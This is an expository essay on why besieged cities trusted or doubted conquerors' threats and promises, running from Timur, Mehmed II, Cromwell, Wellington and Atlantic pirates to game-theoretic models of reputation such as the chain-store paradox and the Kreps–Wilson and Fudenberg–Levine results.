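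European authors gave Timur a tidier system. In their story, he pitched a white tent on the first day of a siege, meaning he would spare everyone if the city surrendered. On the second day he changed it for a red one, meaning he would kill the men, and on the third for a black one, meaning he would kill everybody. The Spanish writer Pedro Mexía told a version in the 1540s, and Christopher Marlowe put it on the London stage in *Tamburlaine the Great* around 1587. The Persian historians closest to Timur describe his sieges at length but do not seem to mention the tents, so the story is probably a legend. It is easy to see why people liked it. Unlike the people of Damascus, the besieged in the story could tell from the tent's colour exactly what would happen if they surrendered that day.

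### Constantinople, 1453

When the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II besieged Constantinople, the defenders could judge his offer by Islamic law as well as by his character. Muslim jurists distinguished between cities that surrendered by agreement, where people kept their property and places of worship, and cities taken by force. Mehmed offered terms at the start of the siege and again in May 1453, after weeks of bombardment. According to the Greek historian Doukas, he promised to let the emperor Constantine XI leave with his officials and goods, and not to harm the inhabitants. Constantine was willing to pay tribute, but answered that neither he nor anyone else had the right to give up the city.

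Mehmed had already captured two small forts nearby and impaled the surviving defenders, some of them within sight of the city walls. The people of Constantinople fought on anyway. Their walls had held against many armies, and they hoped Venice would send a fleet.

Before the final assault Mehmed promised his soldiers three days of plunder, although Doukas writes that the sultan kept the buildings and walls for himself. The promise made his threat very hard to withdraw, even though much of the loss would be his. His troops broke in on 29 May. Kritoboulos, a Greek who wrote a history for Mehmed, put the dead at about 4,000 and the captives at more than 50,000. The figure for captives is probably too high, because the city may have had only about 50,000 people.

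Mehmed seems to have stopped the plunder early. He wanted Constantinople as his capital and needed people to live there. He settled his own share of the captives in the city, forced families to move in from other parts of the empire and appointed a new Greek patriarch. By the late 1470s Constantinople and its suburb Galata had about 16,000 households.

Galata, a Genoese trading town across the harbour from Constantinople, had stayed officially neutral and submitted as soon as the city fell. Within days Mehmed gave its people a written charter that let them keep their houses, goods and churches in return for a tax. He did this even though some men from Galata had helped defend Constantinople, which gave him an excuse to punish the town.

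### The breach as a deadline

In Europe the two-part offer gradually became a custom that officers on both sides understood. Daly (2022) describes its mature form in *Sieges in the Long Eighteenth Century*. The attackers surrounded a fortress and called on its governor to surrender, which he nearly always refused to do. They then dug trenches towards the walls and repeated the offer from time to time, usually on worse terms. Eventually their guns opened a practicable breach, a gap wide enough for troops to storm.

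A governor who wanted to surrender at this point had a drummer beat a signal and raised a white flag. Officers from the two sides then wrote down and signed the terms. In the best case, the garrison marched out with its weapons and belongings and was free to fight again, and the attackers promised not to harm the townspeople. If the governor refused and the attackers fought their way in, they had a customary right to kill the garrison and sack the town. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius compared this cut-off with the Roman rule about the battering ram.

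Like Caesar's ram, the breach was a deadline that both sides could see, but it also made the town more likely to fall. Using the invented losses from the earlier calculation of one city's decision, a town with a 0.3 chance of falling should submit only if it puts the chance that the attacker will keep his promise above 0.875. If a breach raises the town's chance of falling to 0.9, it should submit if it puts the chance that he will keep his promise above just 0.125.

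The custom also made the threat easier to believe because, as at Shakespeare's Harfleur, carrying it out did not depend on the general's own wishes. Soldiers who had watched their friends die on the rubble wanted revenge and regarded plunder as payment for the risk.

Belief in the promise also no longer depended on one man's record, because every European power had fortresses and would sooner or later need terms for its own garrisons. A general who signed an agreement and then killed the prisoners invited the enemy to do the same. Caesar and the Mongols had faced little risk of such retaliation.

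The deadline helped governors as well. A governor who surrendered too soon might lose his honour or even his life. Frederick the Great of Prussia executed the commander of Glatz after the Austrians took the fortress by surprise in 1760. By holding out until the besiegers breached the walls, a governor could show his king that he had done his duty and still save his men.

### Broken promises and the sack of Magdeburg

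A signed agreement was of little use if the general had not paid his soldiers. In March 1527 a representative of the emperor Charles V agreed a truce with Pope Clement VII in return for money. Charles's soldiers in Italy had gone without pay for months and wanted far more than the pope had offered, so they ignored the truce, marched on Rome and sacked it in May. Daly lists regular pay among the reasons that armies became more restrained after the mid-seventeenth century.

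Sometimes the general himself broke the promise, as the Duke of Alba did when he had the garrison of the Dutch town of Haarlem executed after it surrendered to the Spanish in 1573. Daly reports that Alba's men cut the throats of 2,000 soldiers and drowned the rest. The Spanish moved on to Alkmaar, whose people fought off the assault and opened the dykes to flood the besiegers' camp. Alkmaar had its own reasons to fight, but after Haarlem its garrison had little reason to expect mercy if it surrendered.

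The worst sack of the period took place in May 1631, during the Thirty Years' War, at Magdeburg, a Protestant city on the Elbe. Magdeburg had allied with the Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus, who had landed in Germany the year before. Count Tilly, who commanded the Catholic emperor's army, demanded the city's surrender several times, but a Swedish officer there persuaded the citizens to wait for the king. They were still discussing terms when Tilly's men stormed the walls. About 20,000 people died in the killing and the fire, and the fire also destroyed shelter and supplies that Tilly's hungry army badly needed.

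Magdeburg had refused to surrender, so under the old custom Tilly's men could claim a right to sack it. But the massacre made surrender more dangerous for his own men. Protestant printers spread the news across Europe in pamphlets and pictures, and when the emperor's soldiers begged for mercy later in the war, Protestant soldiers offered them "Magdeburg quarter" and killed them.

The effect on Tilly's other targets is less clear. Brandenburg and Saxony, the leading Protestant states in Germany, both joined Sweden within four months. But Gustavus had pointed his guns at Berlin to persuade Brandenburg, and Saxony joined only after Tilly had invaded it. The Saxon city of Leipzig surrendered to Tilly that September, reportedly after he threatened it with Magdeburg's fate. A massacre that made distant princes and soldiers more determined to fight might still frighten a besieged city into surrendering.

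### Drogheda and the towns after it

Oliver Cromwell landed in Ireland in August 1649 to conquer it for the English Parliament. The port of Drogheda, north of Dublin, had a royalist garrison under Sir Arthur Aston. Cromwell brought 12,000 soldiers and eleven heavy siege guns, according to Dorney's *Today in Irish History, Cromwell Storms Drogheda, 11 September 1649*. In a summons of only a few lines, reproduced in Archives Hub's *Viceroys and Chief Secretaries*, he told Aston that he wanted to avoid bloodshed and that if Aston refused to surrender, he would have no cause to blame Cromwell. He did not say how he would treat the garrison if it surrendered.

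Aston refused. Cromwell's men broke in the next day, killed most of the garrison and beat Aston's brains out with his own wooden leg. Daly puts the dead at about 3,500, mostly soldiers, some of whom were killed in cold blood after the fighting. One group in a tower held out a little longer and shot at the troops guarding it. When the group surrendered, Cromwell's soldiers killed the officers and every tenth man, and Cromwell shipped the rest to Barbados.

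Cromwell gave two reasons for the killing in his letter to Speaker Lenthall of 17 September 1649. He called it God's judgement on people who had shed innocent blood, meaning the massacres of Protestant settlers in 1641. That charge did not fit Drogheda well, because the rebels of 1641 had besieged the town and failed to capture it, and many of Aston's soldiers were English. His other reason was that the killing would "tend to prevent the effusion of blood for the future".

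He had acted on the second reason the day after the storm, when he sent a summons, *For the Chief Officer Commanding in Dundalk*, to the next garrison to the north. He wrote that he had offered mercy to Drogheda and that its refusal had brought its fate upon it. If Dundalk refused too, he warned, its commander would know whom to blame. On 16 September, in *Letter 105* of his collected letters, he reported that the enemy were "filled with much terror". The House of Commons had the news printed in a pamphlet, *Letters from Ireland* (1649), with a list of the commanders killed and the number of officers and soldiers who had died.

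At first the towns behaved as Cromwell had predicted. The garrisons of Dundalk and Trim left before his troops arrived, and Carlingford and Newry soon fell. The royalist commander, the Marquess of Ormond, complained that people were so terrified he could hardly persuade them to defend themselves. His complaint is valuable evidence because he had no reason to flatter Cromwell. But he had also lost some of his best soldiers at Drogheda, and these weak places would have been hard to hold.

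In October the governor of Wexford, a port in the south-east, spent several days negotiating terms with Cromwell. During the talks, the captain of the castle let Cromwell's men in, and they attacked the town without waiting for orders. They killed between 1,500 and 2,000 soldiers and civilians. Cromwell had hoped to use Wexford as winter quarters and admitted that it was now too badly damaged. He did not punish his soldiers, so other towns had reason to wonder whether it was safe even to negotiate with him.

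New Ross surrendered a week later, once Cromwell's guns had made a breach, and he let its garrison march away. Waterford held out until he gave up the siege in December. Kilkenny fought off several attacks in March 1650 and then got good terms, although plague had killed much of its garrison. In May, Cromwell lost perhaps 2,000 men in a failed assault on Clonmel. The garrison ran out of ammunition and slipped away at night, and the mayor negotiated a surrender without mentioning that the soldiers had gone. Cromwell was angry when he found out but kept the agreement.

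The quickest collapses came in the first few weeks, the towns that fought in 1650 did better than Drogheda had, and the last Irish towns held out until 1652. If terror had worked as Cromwell said it would, resistance should have become rarer. He seems to have won several of the later surrenders by offering decent terms and keeping them.

### Wellington's regret

Sieges in western Europe became much less murderous in the eighteenth century. The Duke of Marlborough conducted 26 sieges in the Low Countries between 1702 and 1711, all of which ended in negotiated surrender. Fear of a sack can only partly explain this. Heavier guns had also made a breach almost impossible to defend, and kings no longer expected governors to try. Louis XIV reportedly told one overeager officer in 1710 that playing the hero at the wrong time would make him a laughing stock.

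The custom failed when the two sides disagreed about whether the deadline for surrender had passed. At Bergen-op-Zoom in 1747, the Dutch defenders judged that the breach could not be stormed and kept fighting. The French got through it in a surprise attack and killed about 2,000 civilians. Harsh examples did not always deter resistance either. In 1707 the Duke of Berwick had the Spanish town of Xativa razed to frighten others out of resisting, but seven years later the people of Barcelona held out against him even after he had stormed the walls. He still granted them their lives and property.

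Napoleon deliberately broke with the custom in 1810 by ordering governors to go on defending a fortress after a breach. Daly's *Surrender* (2022), another chapter of the same book, connects the order with a wider military culture that had come to admire obstinate defence. The Duke of Wellington met this kind of defence in Spain in 1812, at Ciudad Rodrigo in January and at Badajoz in April. Both French garrisons refused to surrender at the breach, so he had to storm the fortresses.

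In 1820 Wellington wrote to the politician George Canning that the defenders of a stormed fortress had no claim to quarter. He thought governors of the previous century had surrendered once their walls were breached because they understood this, and that the French had since taken advantage of "the humanity of modern warfare". He argued that killing such garrisons was "not a useless effusion of blood", because killing the garrison of Ciudad Rodrigo would probably have saved him 5,000 men at Badajoz.

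The number is too high. The assault on Badajoz cost 3,713 men. If the French had surrendered at the breach, Wellington would have saved those men but not the ones already lost in the trenches. His explanation had also changed. Just after the assault, he told the war secretary, Lord Liverpool, that he could have forced the fortress to surrender if he had had trained engineers to extend the trenches to the walls.

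Wellington was probably right that mercy at Ciudad Rodrigo made the French less afraid to fight on at Badajoz. But their governor, Phillipon, also had Napoleon's orders to consider, and his men had a good chance of holding the breaches. They did hold them, and Wellington's troops got in instead by climbing ladders at the castle and at a bastion on the other side of the town. Most of the garrison then surrendered, which they might not have done if they had expected to be killed.

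The French marshal Suchet had recently tried the harsher policy. In June 1811 his soldiers hunted down and killed a large part of the Spanish garrison of Tarragona. Suchet told its wounded governor, Contreras, that the laws of war allowed him to execute a governor who did not surrender once the walls were breached. Contreras answered that no law forbade him to repel an assault if he thought he could. That autumn the Spanish garrison of Sagunto beat off two French assaults and surrendered only after Suchet had defeated a relief army. In January 1812 he warned the commander of Valencia that he would be unable to restrain his men if they took the city by storm, and it surrendered the next day. By then a Spanish army was trapped inside with little hope of rescue, so the example of Tarragona may not have been decisive.

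Wellington's letter leaves out the people of Badajoz. His soldiers spared the French and sacked the town for about three days. The Lieber Institute's essay on the sack of cities estimates that around 125 civilians were killed, far fewer than the town's reputation suggests. The victims were Spaniards who had no say in whether the garrison surrendered, and a French governor had little reason to fear a sack that his own men would survive.

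Lawmakers later banned the practice. In 1863 the Lieber Code, a set of rules for the Union army in the American Civil War, made sacking a captured town punishable by death. The Hague rules of 1899 and their 1907 revision prohibited pillaging a town "even when taken by assault", killing enemies who had surrendered, and declaring that there would be no quarter. A commander who obeys these rules can still offer a garrison good terms, but he can no longer threaten to kill the men if they refuse.

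### The pirates' black flag

A pirate ship often had three times as many men and guns as its victim, but even a hopeless defence could kill pirates, damage their ship or sink the cargo they wanted. So they promised to spare crews that surrendered and to slaughter crews that fought. Pirates had no part in the customs that European officers shared, and had to make this promise believable in other ways. *Pirational choice* (2010), by the economist Peter Leeson, studies how they did it, concentrating on the years 1716 to 1726, when about 2,000 pirates at a time were attacking merchant ships in the Atlantic, the Caribbean and the Indian Ocean.

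Killing a crew after a fight brought no immediate profit and risked another struggle. Leeson argues that pirates did it for their reputation. In his model, the merchant crew chooses whether to resist, and the pirates then choose whether to kill. He assumes that pirates would rather kill a crew that has resisted and spare one that has surrendered. The crew foresees this, so it surrenders and lives. The result depends on these preferences, which already include the value of a reputation. Game theorists have built models that try to explain where that value comes from.

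A merchant crew also had to know who was attacking. Spanish coast guards (*guardas costas*) also seized foreign ships, but they held government commissions and were not supposed to kill prisoners, so crews were more willing to fight them. In 1718 Captain William Wyer asked his men whether they would defend their ship against an unknown ship that was approaching. They said they would fight Spaniards to the death but would not fight pirates. The approaching ship turned out to be Blackbeard's, and the crew abandoned their own.

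Leeson explains the Jolly Roger, the pirates' black flag, as a signal that told victims which kind of raider they faced. A court would hang a captured pirate whether or not he had flown it, so the flag added almost nothing to his risk. A coast guard who flew it gave a court evidence that he was a pirate and could lose the protection of his commission. If easier surrenders are worth *g* to him, hanging is a loss of *H*, and the flag raises his chance of being hanged by *p*, he gains by flying it only if *g* > *pH*. If *g* is 20 and *H* is 1,000, *p* must be below 2 per cent for him to gain.

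If no coast guard ever used the flag, merchant crews could be certain what it meant, which economists call a separating equilibrium. In practice the navy was often far away, *p* was small and some coast guards cheated. One captain from Puerto Rico raised a black flag when he met weak ships and produced his Spanish commission when he met strong ones. Leeson concludes that the signal was imperfect but still useful. He quotes a crew of five pirates who joked that their flag was as good as fifty more men.

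Weak crews could also damage the flag's reputation by losing fights under it. Leeson thinks this is why captains added their own designs, such as skeletons, hourglasses and bleeding hearts. Bartholomew Roberts, furious with the governors of Barbados and Martinique for sending ships after him, flew a flag that showed him standing on their skulls.

After a crew surrendered, the pirates still had to find the valuables. Hidden or discarded valuables were harder to detect than cannon fire, since the pirates could not easily tell whether someone had hidden a ring or dropped a purse overboard. Leeson divides their torture into two kinds. One forced captives to reveal hidden loot, which the pirates could then take. The other punished people for destroying loot they could never recover, and it made sense only if later captives heard about it. When one captain dropped a bag of 11,000 gold coins into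 the sea, the pirate Edward Low cut off his lips, broiled them in front of him and murdered all 32 people in the crew.

Newspapers spread these stories. The *Boston News-Letter* reported in 1718 that pirates had butchered crews that resisted and that sailors now refused to fight. It also printed stories of pirates who treated obedient captives politely, and an excerpt from the written rules of Low's crew that promised quarter to anyone who asked for it. The murder of the 32 sailors is hard to reconcile with that rule, since most of them presumably had no part in what happened to the gold.

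Leeson's sources are trial records, newspapers, letters from colonial governors, captives' memoirs and *A General History of the Pyrates*, a pseudonymous and partly invented book from the 1720s. Newspapers had more reason to report a spectacular torture than a routine robbery. Leeson calls his account "unavoidably conjectural". He has many stories but no count of how many ships resisted or surrendered, or of what happened to each crew. He relies on other historians for his claim that most ships surrendered without a fight.

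Merchant sailors also had reason to surrender because they were outnumbered and the cargo usually belonged to someone else. The best evidence that they expected mercy is a British law of 1721 that tried to force armed merchant ships to fight back. Parliament would hardly have needed the law if crews had thought pirates would kill them anyway.

In an interview with Scientific American, *What Would Blackbeard Do?*, Leeson tests his theory by arguing that if pirates had simply been mad or cruel, they would not have limited their cruelty to occasions when it benefited them. The test is fair, but his evidence is too selective to settle it. He cites a historian's claim that Blackbeard killed nobody before his last battle, and takes this as a sign that Blackbeard's reputation was effective. But Leeson explains Low's murders as a way to build a reputation and Blackbeard's restraint as a result of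 having one, so it is hard to see how any pirate captain's behavior could count against his theory.

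## Game theory of reputation since 1966

In Leeson's account, pirates killed crews that resisted because each killing protected a reputation that made later ships easier to capture. Game theorists have tried to work out when that reasoning holds for someone who would rather not carry out the threat. Most of them wrote about companies and their rivals, or sellers and their customers, but their models apply to conquerors with little change.

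### A threat needs a safe way out

The rule that a threat works only if those who give way are then safe comes from Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). He gave the example of hinting to one of his children that bad behaviour would make him angry, only for another child to ruin the threat by pointing out that "Daddy's mad already". Libraries that want their books back and governments that want rebels to surrender face the same difficulty, so they offer amnesties.

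Schelling distinguished deterrence, a threat meant to stop someone from acting, from "compellence", his own word for a threat meant to make someone act. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, since it succeeds as long as the target doesn't act. A compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the target never has to comply, and the deadline must leave enough time to do so. The target also has to know how much is enough, since an order to "go back", unlike "stop", leaves open how far. A summons to open the gates is compellent, so it worked best with a clear deadline, such as the moment Caesar's battering ram touched the wall, and a demand that did not keep growing, as Rome's did at Carthage.

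Schelling thought that a long record of keeping promises could make people believe the next one. In 1978 the German economist Reinhard Selten showed that it is surprisingly hard to explain why anyone should pay attention to such a record.

### The chain-store paradox

In *The chain store paradox*, Selten (1978) imagined a company with a shop in each of twenty towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens one, the company can share the market or start a price war that loses money for both. Intuitively, the company should fight the early rivals to frighten off the later ones.

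Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, gave the game simple payoffs. With a conqueror in place of the company and a row of cities in place of the rivals, they are:

| What happens | City's payoff | Conqueror's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The city submits | 0 | *a* |
| The city resists and he relents | *b* | 0 |
| The city resists and he destroys it | −(1 − *b*) | −1 |

Here *b* lies between 0 and 1, and *a* is greater than 1, so the conqueror gains more from one surrender than he loses by destroying one city. If a city that resists saves a tribute of 20 when he relents, and loses 80 more than that tribute when he destroys it, its *b* is 0.2.

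Suppose everyone knows there are 100 cities. When the conqueror reaches the last one, he has nobody left to frighten, so he would lose 1 by destroying it and gain nothing. The last city knows this and resists. Destroying the 99th city would therefore not make the last one submit, so the conqueror has no reason to destroy it. The 99th city knows this and resists too. The same reasoning applies to the 98th city and every city before it, so all 100 resist and he relents every time.

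Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that this result is strange because even if the conqueror had destroyed every city that resisted so far, the next one would still expect him to relent. In the abstract of an earlier version of his paper, Selten (1974) called the result a "disturbing disagreement" between game theory and plausible behaviour. He thought a theory of limited rationality would be needed to explain what people really do.

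Milgrom and Roberts trace the paradox to the assumption that every city knows exactly what the conqueror wants, knows that all the other cities know it, knows that they know that it knows, and so on. Real cities never had this much information.

### How a small doubt restores the threat

Both 1982 papers solve the paradox by making the cities slightly unsure what kind of conqueror they face. In Kreps and Wilson's version, the cities believe there is a small chance, *p*, that he is a committed type, who always destroys a city that resists. Otherwise he is an ordinary conqueror with the payoffs in the table. If an ordinary conqueror relents once, the cities know he is ordinary, Selten's argument applies to the remaining cities, and none submits. An ordinary conqueror therefore has a reason to imitate the committed type.

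A city that resists gains *b* if the conqueror relents and loses 1 − *b* if he destroys it. If the city puts the chance of destruction at *f*, resisting is worth *b*(1 − *f*) − (1 − *b*)*f* = *b* − *f* on average. Submitting is worth 0, so the city submits if *f* is greater than *b*.

An ordinary conqueror always relents at the last city, so the city submits only if *p* is greater than *b*. Now suppose two cities are left, *b* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.3.

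- If an ordinary conqueror always destroyed the first of the two cities, the second would learn nothing from it. It would still believe there was a 0.3 chance that he was committed, and it would resist. He would have destroyed a city for nothing.
- If he never destroyed the first city, then destroying it would prove that he was committed and make the second one submit. It would then pay him to do it after all.

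The only stable solution is for him to destroy the first city some of the time, just often enough that the second city, after seeing the destruction, thinks there is a 0.5 chance that he is committed. At that chance, the second city is indifferent between submitting and resisting. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, the total chance of destruction must then be 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. That is greater than *b*, so the first city submits, although it would resist if it were the last.

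The same step works for longer rows of cities. With *n* cities left, the chance that he destroys one that resists is *p* ÷ *b*ⁿ⁻¹, or 1 if that figure is above 1. A city therefore submits for certain when

*p* > *b*ⁿ.

Because *b* is less than 1, *b*ⁿ shrinks quickly as *n* grows, so even a tiny suspicion is enough to make a city submit when many cities remain. Suppose *b* is 0.5, *p* is 0.01 and there are 100 cities. 0.5⁷ (about 0.008) is below *p* and 0.5⁶ (about 0.016) is above it, so a city submits for certain as long as at least seven are left, counting itself. The first 94 cities therefore submit, and the conqueror doesn't have to destroy any of them.

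The 95th city resists because it puts the chance of destruction at only 0.32. If the conqueror relents, the last five cities also resist. If he destroys the 95th, the probability they assign to his being committed to destroying cities that resist rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 32, which leaves the 96th city undecided between resisting and submitting.

| *b* | *p* | Cities out of 100 that submit for certain |
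|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 94 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 91 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 57 |

If the suspicion is ten times smaller, the conqueror gets only three fewer surrenders. A change in *b* matters much more. When destruction is far worse than paying tribute, *b* is low and almost every city submits, but a demand so harsh that a city has little more to lose by fighting raises *b* and leads many more cities to resist.

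### What the result depends on

The cities in this model see everything that happened to earlier cities, agree on the value of *p* and know how many cities are left. One act of mercy towards a city that resisted permanently destroys the conqueror's reputation. Kreps and Wilson admit that this fragility favors their result, and they think a reputation is more powerful when it is easier to lose. Jebe and Sübetei kept their reputation for ferocity even though they rode past strong towns that defied them, so real reputations can survive some exceptions.

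The conqueror also has to care about the future. Kreps and Wilson show that an ordinary conqueror relents the first time a city resists if he values what happens at the next city at less than 1 ÷ (*a* + 1) of what happens at this one. If *a* is 2, the cut-off is one third.

A more important omission, for sieges, is the chance that the conqueror fails to take the city. If he succeeds with probability *s*, the average value of resisting becomes *b* − *sf*. When *s* is lower than *b*, the city should resist even if its people are certain that he destroys every city he captures, as the people of Tyre may have reasoned.

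Milgrom and Roberts allow for cities that would rather be destroyed than submit. In their model, conquerors also differ in how much they lose by destroying a city, and some never destroy one. Let each surrender be worth 1 to the conqueror, let *q* be the share of cities that will resist whatever happens, and let *δ* be the value he puts today on a gain of 1 at the next city. With a very long row of cities ahead, he should be willing to pay for a fearsome reputation if destroying a city costs him less than

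*δ*(1 − *q*) ÷ [1 − *δ*(1 − *q*)].

If *δ* is 0.9 and no city is that stubborn, the conqueror should be willing to lose up to the value of 9 surrenders to destroy one city. If a tenth of the cities are that stubborn, the limit falls to about 4.3, and if half of them are, it falls to about 0.8. Stubborn cities lower the limit because he gets no surrender from them and has to keep taking losses to destroy them. The Mongols' habit of killing professional soldiers who surrendered probably made more garrisons this stubborn.

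Each city in these models makes only one decision, so it has no reason to build a reputation of its own, but a king who defends several cities does. Kreps and Wilson also studied a single opponent who meets the stronger side repeatedly and might himself be a type who never backs down. Both sides then fight on at a loss, hoping the other will give up first. Each round of fighting makes both look more committed, until one gives way or each is sure the other never will. The Song dynasty's forty-year resistance to the Mongols looks more like this contest than like the row of 100 cities.

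Kreps and Wilson acknowledged that their result depends heavily on the doubt they chose to put into the model. They suspected that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing other small doubts, and wrote that game theory can't be used to determine which doubt is right. The model shows that an ordinary conqueror could gain by acting like a fanatic, but not that any particular conqueror did so or that his targets reasoned this way.

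### The promise and the last city

The promise to spare a city that submits can be modelled as a game of trust. The city decides whether to open its gates, and the conqueror then decides whether to keep his word. If everyone knows which city is last, the promise fails for the same reason the threat did. An ordinary conqueror would plunder the last city if it submitted, because no later city could refuse him in response. The last city therefore keeps its gates shut, so he gains nothing by sparing the one before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first city.

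At the last city, an ordinary conqueror would carry out neither his threat nor his promise. He would relent if the city resisted and plunder it if it submitted, so a city that knew it was the last and that he was ordinary would certainly fight.

A small chance, *p*, that the conqueror always keeps his word makes his promise credible too. Suppose a city is 1 better off if he keeps his promise than if he breaks it, and *h* worse off if he breaks it than if it had resisted. The city opens its gates if it thinks the chance that he will keep his promise is above *h*. By the same steps as before, this holds when *p* > *h*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of cities left. The earlier calculation for a city with an even chance of holding out gave a threshold of 0.625. With that value for *h* and a *p* of 0.01, the first 91 of 100 cities open their gates.

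A conqueror who is running out of cities needs some other reason to keep his word. The most obvious is future taxes. Suppose that plundering a city would bring him 50 at once and taxing it would bring him 10 a year, starting now. If he values each year's income at *δ* times the previous year's, the taxes are worth 10 ÷ (1 − *δ*), which is more than 50 only if *δ* is above 0.8. An old man, or a raider who expects to be gone by spring, may value future income less than that. A conqueror may also need the city's men to guard its walls against a rival, and he would lose their help if he plundered their homes.

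Hostages would guarantee a conqueror's promise only if he left someone he valued in the city's hands, but usually the city gave hostages to him. Schelling describes British air raids on the villages of Arab tribes that had been raiding. The terms for ending the bombing included hostages and a fine. Holding hostages made it easier for the British to stop bombing, because they could enforce good behaviour later without resuming it.

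A reputation can also solve the problem if it outlives the man who built it. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, models a series of sellers who each trade for only a short time but can buy a respected name and later sell it. In his example, an honest seller earns 1 and a cheat earns 2, but cheating ruins the name, which leaves the cheat nothing to sell. If the name sells for more than 1, each owner does better to be honest. A conqueror can't sell his name, but he can leave it to his sons. A general who damages his state's reputation can also lose his career. This works only while each successor expects the next one to value the name. If people think the dynasty is about to fall, its rulers have little reason to protect its name, and others have little reason to trust its promises.

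The last-target problem also disappears if there is no known last target, as with a khan who claims the whole world. Milgrom and Roberts note that with an endless line of targets, it is easy to find an equilibrium (a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own) where the threat is credible. But many other equilibria also exist, so the theory no longer predicts which one will occur.

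### How many cities can doubt a patient conqueror

The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine found a more general result in 1989, in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. Their long-lived player faces one short-lived opponent after another, each of whom can see his past actions. The opponents believe there is at least a small chance that he is committed to one particular action. If he always takes that action, only a limited number of opponents can act as though he won't.

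For the threat to destroy cities that resist, the argument is short. A city resists only if it puts the chance of destruction at *b* or less. If he then destroys it, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief that he is committed by at least 1 ÷ *b*. That belief starts at *p* and can't rise above 1, so the number of cities that resist can't be more than

*k* = ln *p* ÷ ln *b*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With *p* at 0.01 and *b* at 0.5, *k* is 6.6, so at most six cities can ever resist a conqueror who always destroys those that do.

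This puts a floor under what he can expect. Let *V*\* be his payoff from a city that fully believes him and *V*ₘᵢₙ his payoff from one that doesn't. In the worst case all the doubters come first. His average payoff, counting later cities for less, is then at least

*δ*ᵏ*V*\* + (1 − *δ*ᵏ)*V*ₘᵢₙ.

Suppose that the conqueror gains 2 from a surrender and loses 1 by destroying a city, and that there are six doubters. If he is patient, with a *δ* of 0.99, he can count on an average of at least 1.82, close to the 2 he would get if everyone submitted. The guaranteed average falls to 0.59 if *δ* is 0.9, and to −0.21 if it is 0.8. The last figure is worse than he would get by relenting every time, so an impatient conqueror may be better off relenting than carrying out six massacres.

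The bound applies to every equilibrium of the game and doesn't require anyone to know which city will be last. It also implies that a conqueror who always carries out his threat should meet less and less resistance, which history could contradict. Cromwell's later sieges in Ireland and the Mongol campaign of 1219 to 1222 don't clearly show that pattern. But the bound assumes that the conqueror can take any city and that everyone hears what he has done, and neither was true in those wars.

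### What later cities can see

In the example where 94 cities submit, the belief that the conqueror is committed stays at 1 in 100 because nobody tests him. The 94th city knows that 93 others were afraid, but it knows no more about him than the first did. If people's suspicion that he is committed fades over the years, he has no recent massacre to revive it. A long run of surrenders might then end suddenly when one city decides that he is bluffing.

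The promise has a worse problem, because a city that doubts it keeps its gates shut and gives the conqueror no chance to prove that he meant it. A city that doubts the threat resists, which does give him that chance. Suppose again that *h* is 0.625 and *p* is 0.01, but only five cities are left. Since 0.625⁵ is about 0.095, which is greater than *p*, the first city refuses to open its gates. The other four learn nothing from this and refuse too, even if he would have spared them all.

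A conqueror can show mercy before others have to rely on it by sparing people who never chose to trust him. Caesar did this when he released captured officers at Auximum, Sulmo and Corfinium. But some of the people he spared had opposed him, and sparing them could make resistance look less dangerous.

Later cities also hear about only some of what happened, often from a few refugees. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a leader who commits to a fixed mixture of actions, while his followers see only a few examples of what he does. The ideal mixture usually leaves followers indifferent between two choices, so a small error in what they observe can lead them to make the one the leader doesn't want. The proposed remedy is to change the mixture slightly so that followers prefer the choice he wants.

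If *b* is 0.5, a conqueror who wants to frighten cities while destroying as few as possible needs to destroy only just over half of those that resist. But a city that has heard of three cases, and goes by what happened in most of them, will conclude about half the time that he usually relents. If he destroys 80 per cent of the cities that resist, the chance that at least two of the three cases end in destruction rises to about 90 per cent. If he destroys all of them, the city will reach the right conclusion from any three cases. A rule without exceptions requires more destruction, but people can learn it from a few stories.

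Pei's *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) models buyers who can see whether each earlier buyer trusted a seller, but know how he treated only the most recent few. A city is in a similar position if it knows which of its neighbours opened their gates but has reliable news from only one or two of them. Pei proves that the seller's reputation can then be almost worthless to him, however patient he is and whatever finite number of recent cases each buyer sees.

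In Pei's model, patience can slow learning. A very patient seller will behave well even if doing so makes the next buyer only slightly more likely to trust him, because the rewards of trust can last forever. Buyers can therefore respond very weakly to good behaviour without giving him a reason to stop. Later buyers then learn very little from those responses, and trust takes so long to develop that the delay cancels most of its value. This is only one of the model's possible outcomes. However, buyers in the model can observe the seller's effort even when they refuse to buy, whereas cities can't observe a conqueror's mercy towards those who submit if no city does. Cities should therefore find it even harder to learn.

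Pei also finds that reporting only bad products does not fix the problem. Certifying good products does, even if inspectors check just a few, provided that no bad product can be certified. By this reasoning, a conqueror gains more from news of cities he spared than from an absence of news about broken promises. The refugee from Bukhara had not passed on any news of spared cities.

A conqueror negotiating with several cities at once has a further difficulty, because each city can see how he treats the others. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, model a central player in two simultaneous disputes. Each of the three players might be an unyielding type who never gives way, and a player's reputation is the probability that he is that type. Delay hurts everyone, and the first to give way in a dispute gets the smaller share. The central player is the same type in both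 disputes, so if he gives way in one, the other opponent learns that he is not unyielding.

Suppose a conqueror has a reputation of 0.2. If he were bargaining only with a weak town whose reputation was 0.1, the town would give way at once with probability 1 − 0.1/0.2, or one half. If he were bargaining only with a fortress whose reputation was 0.4, he would give way at once with probability one half. When the two disputes are linked, he and the fortress both do worse than they would if the disputes were separate, and the town does better. He can't secretly make an exception for either of them, and the more he has at stake at the fortress, the more the town benefits.

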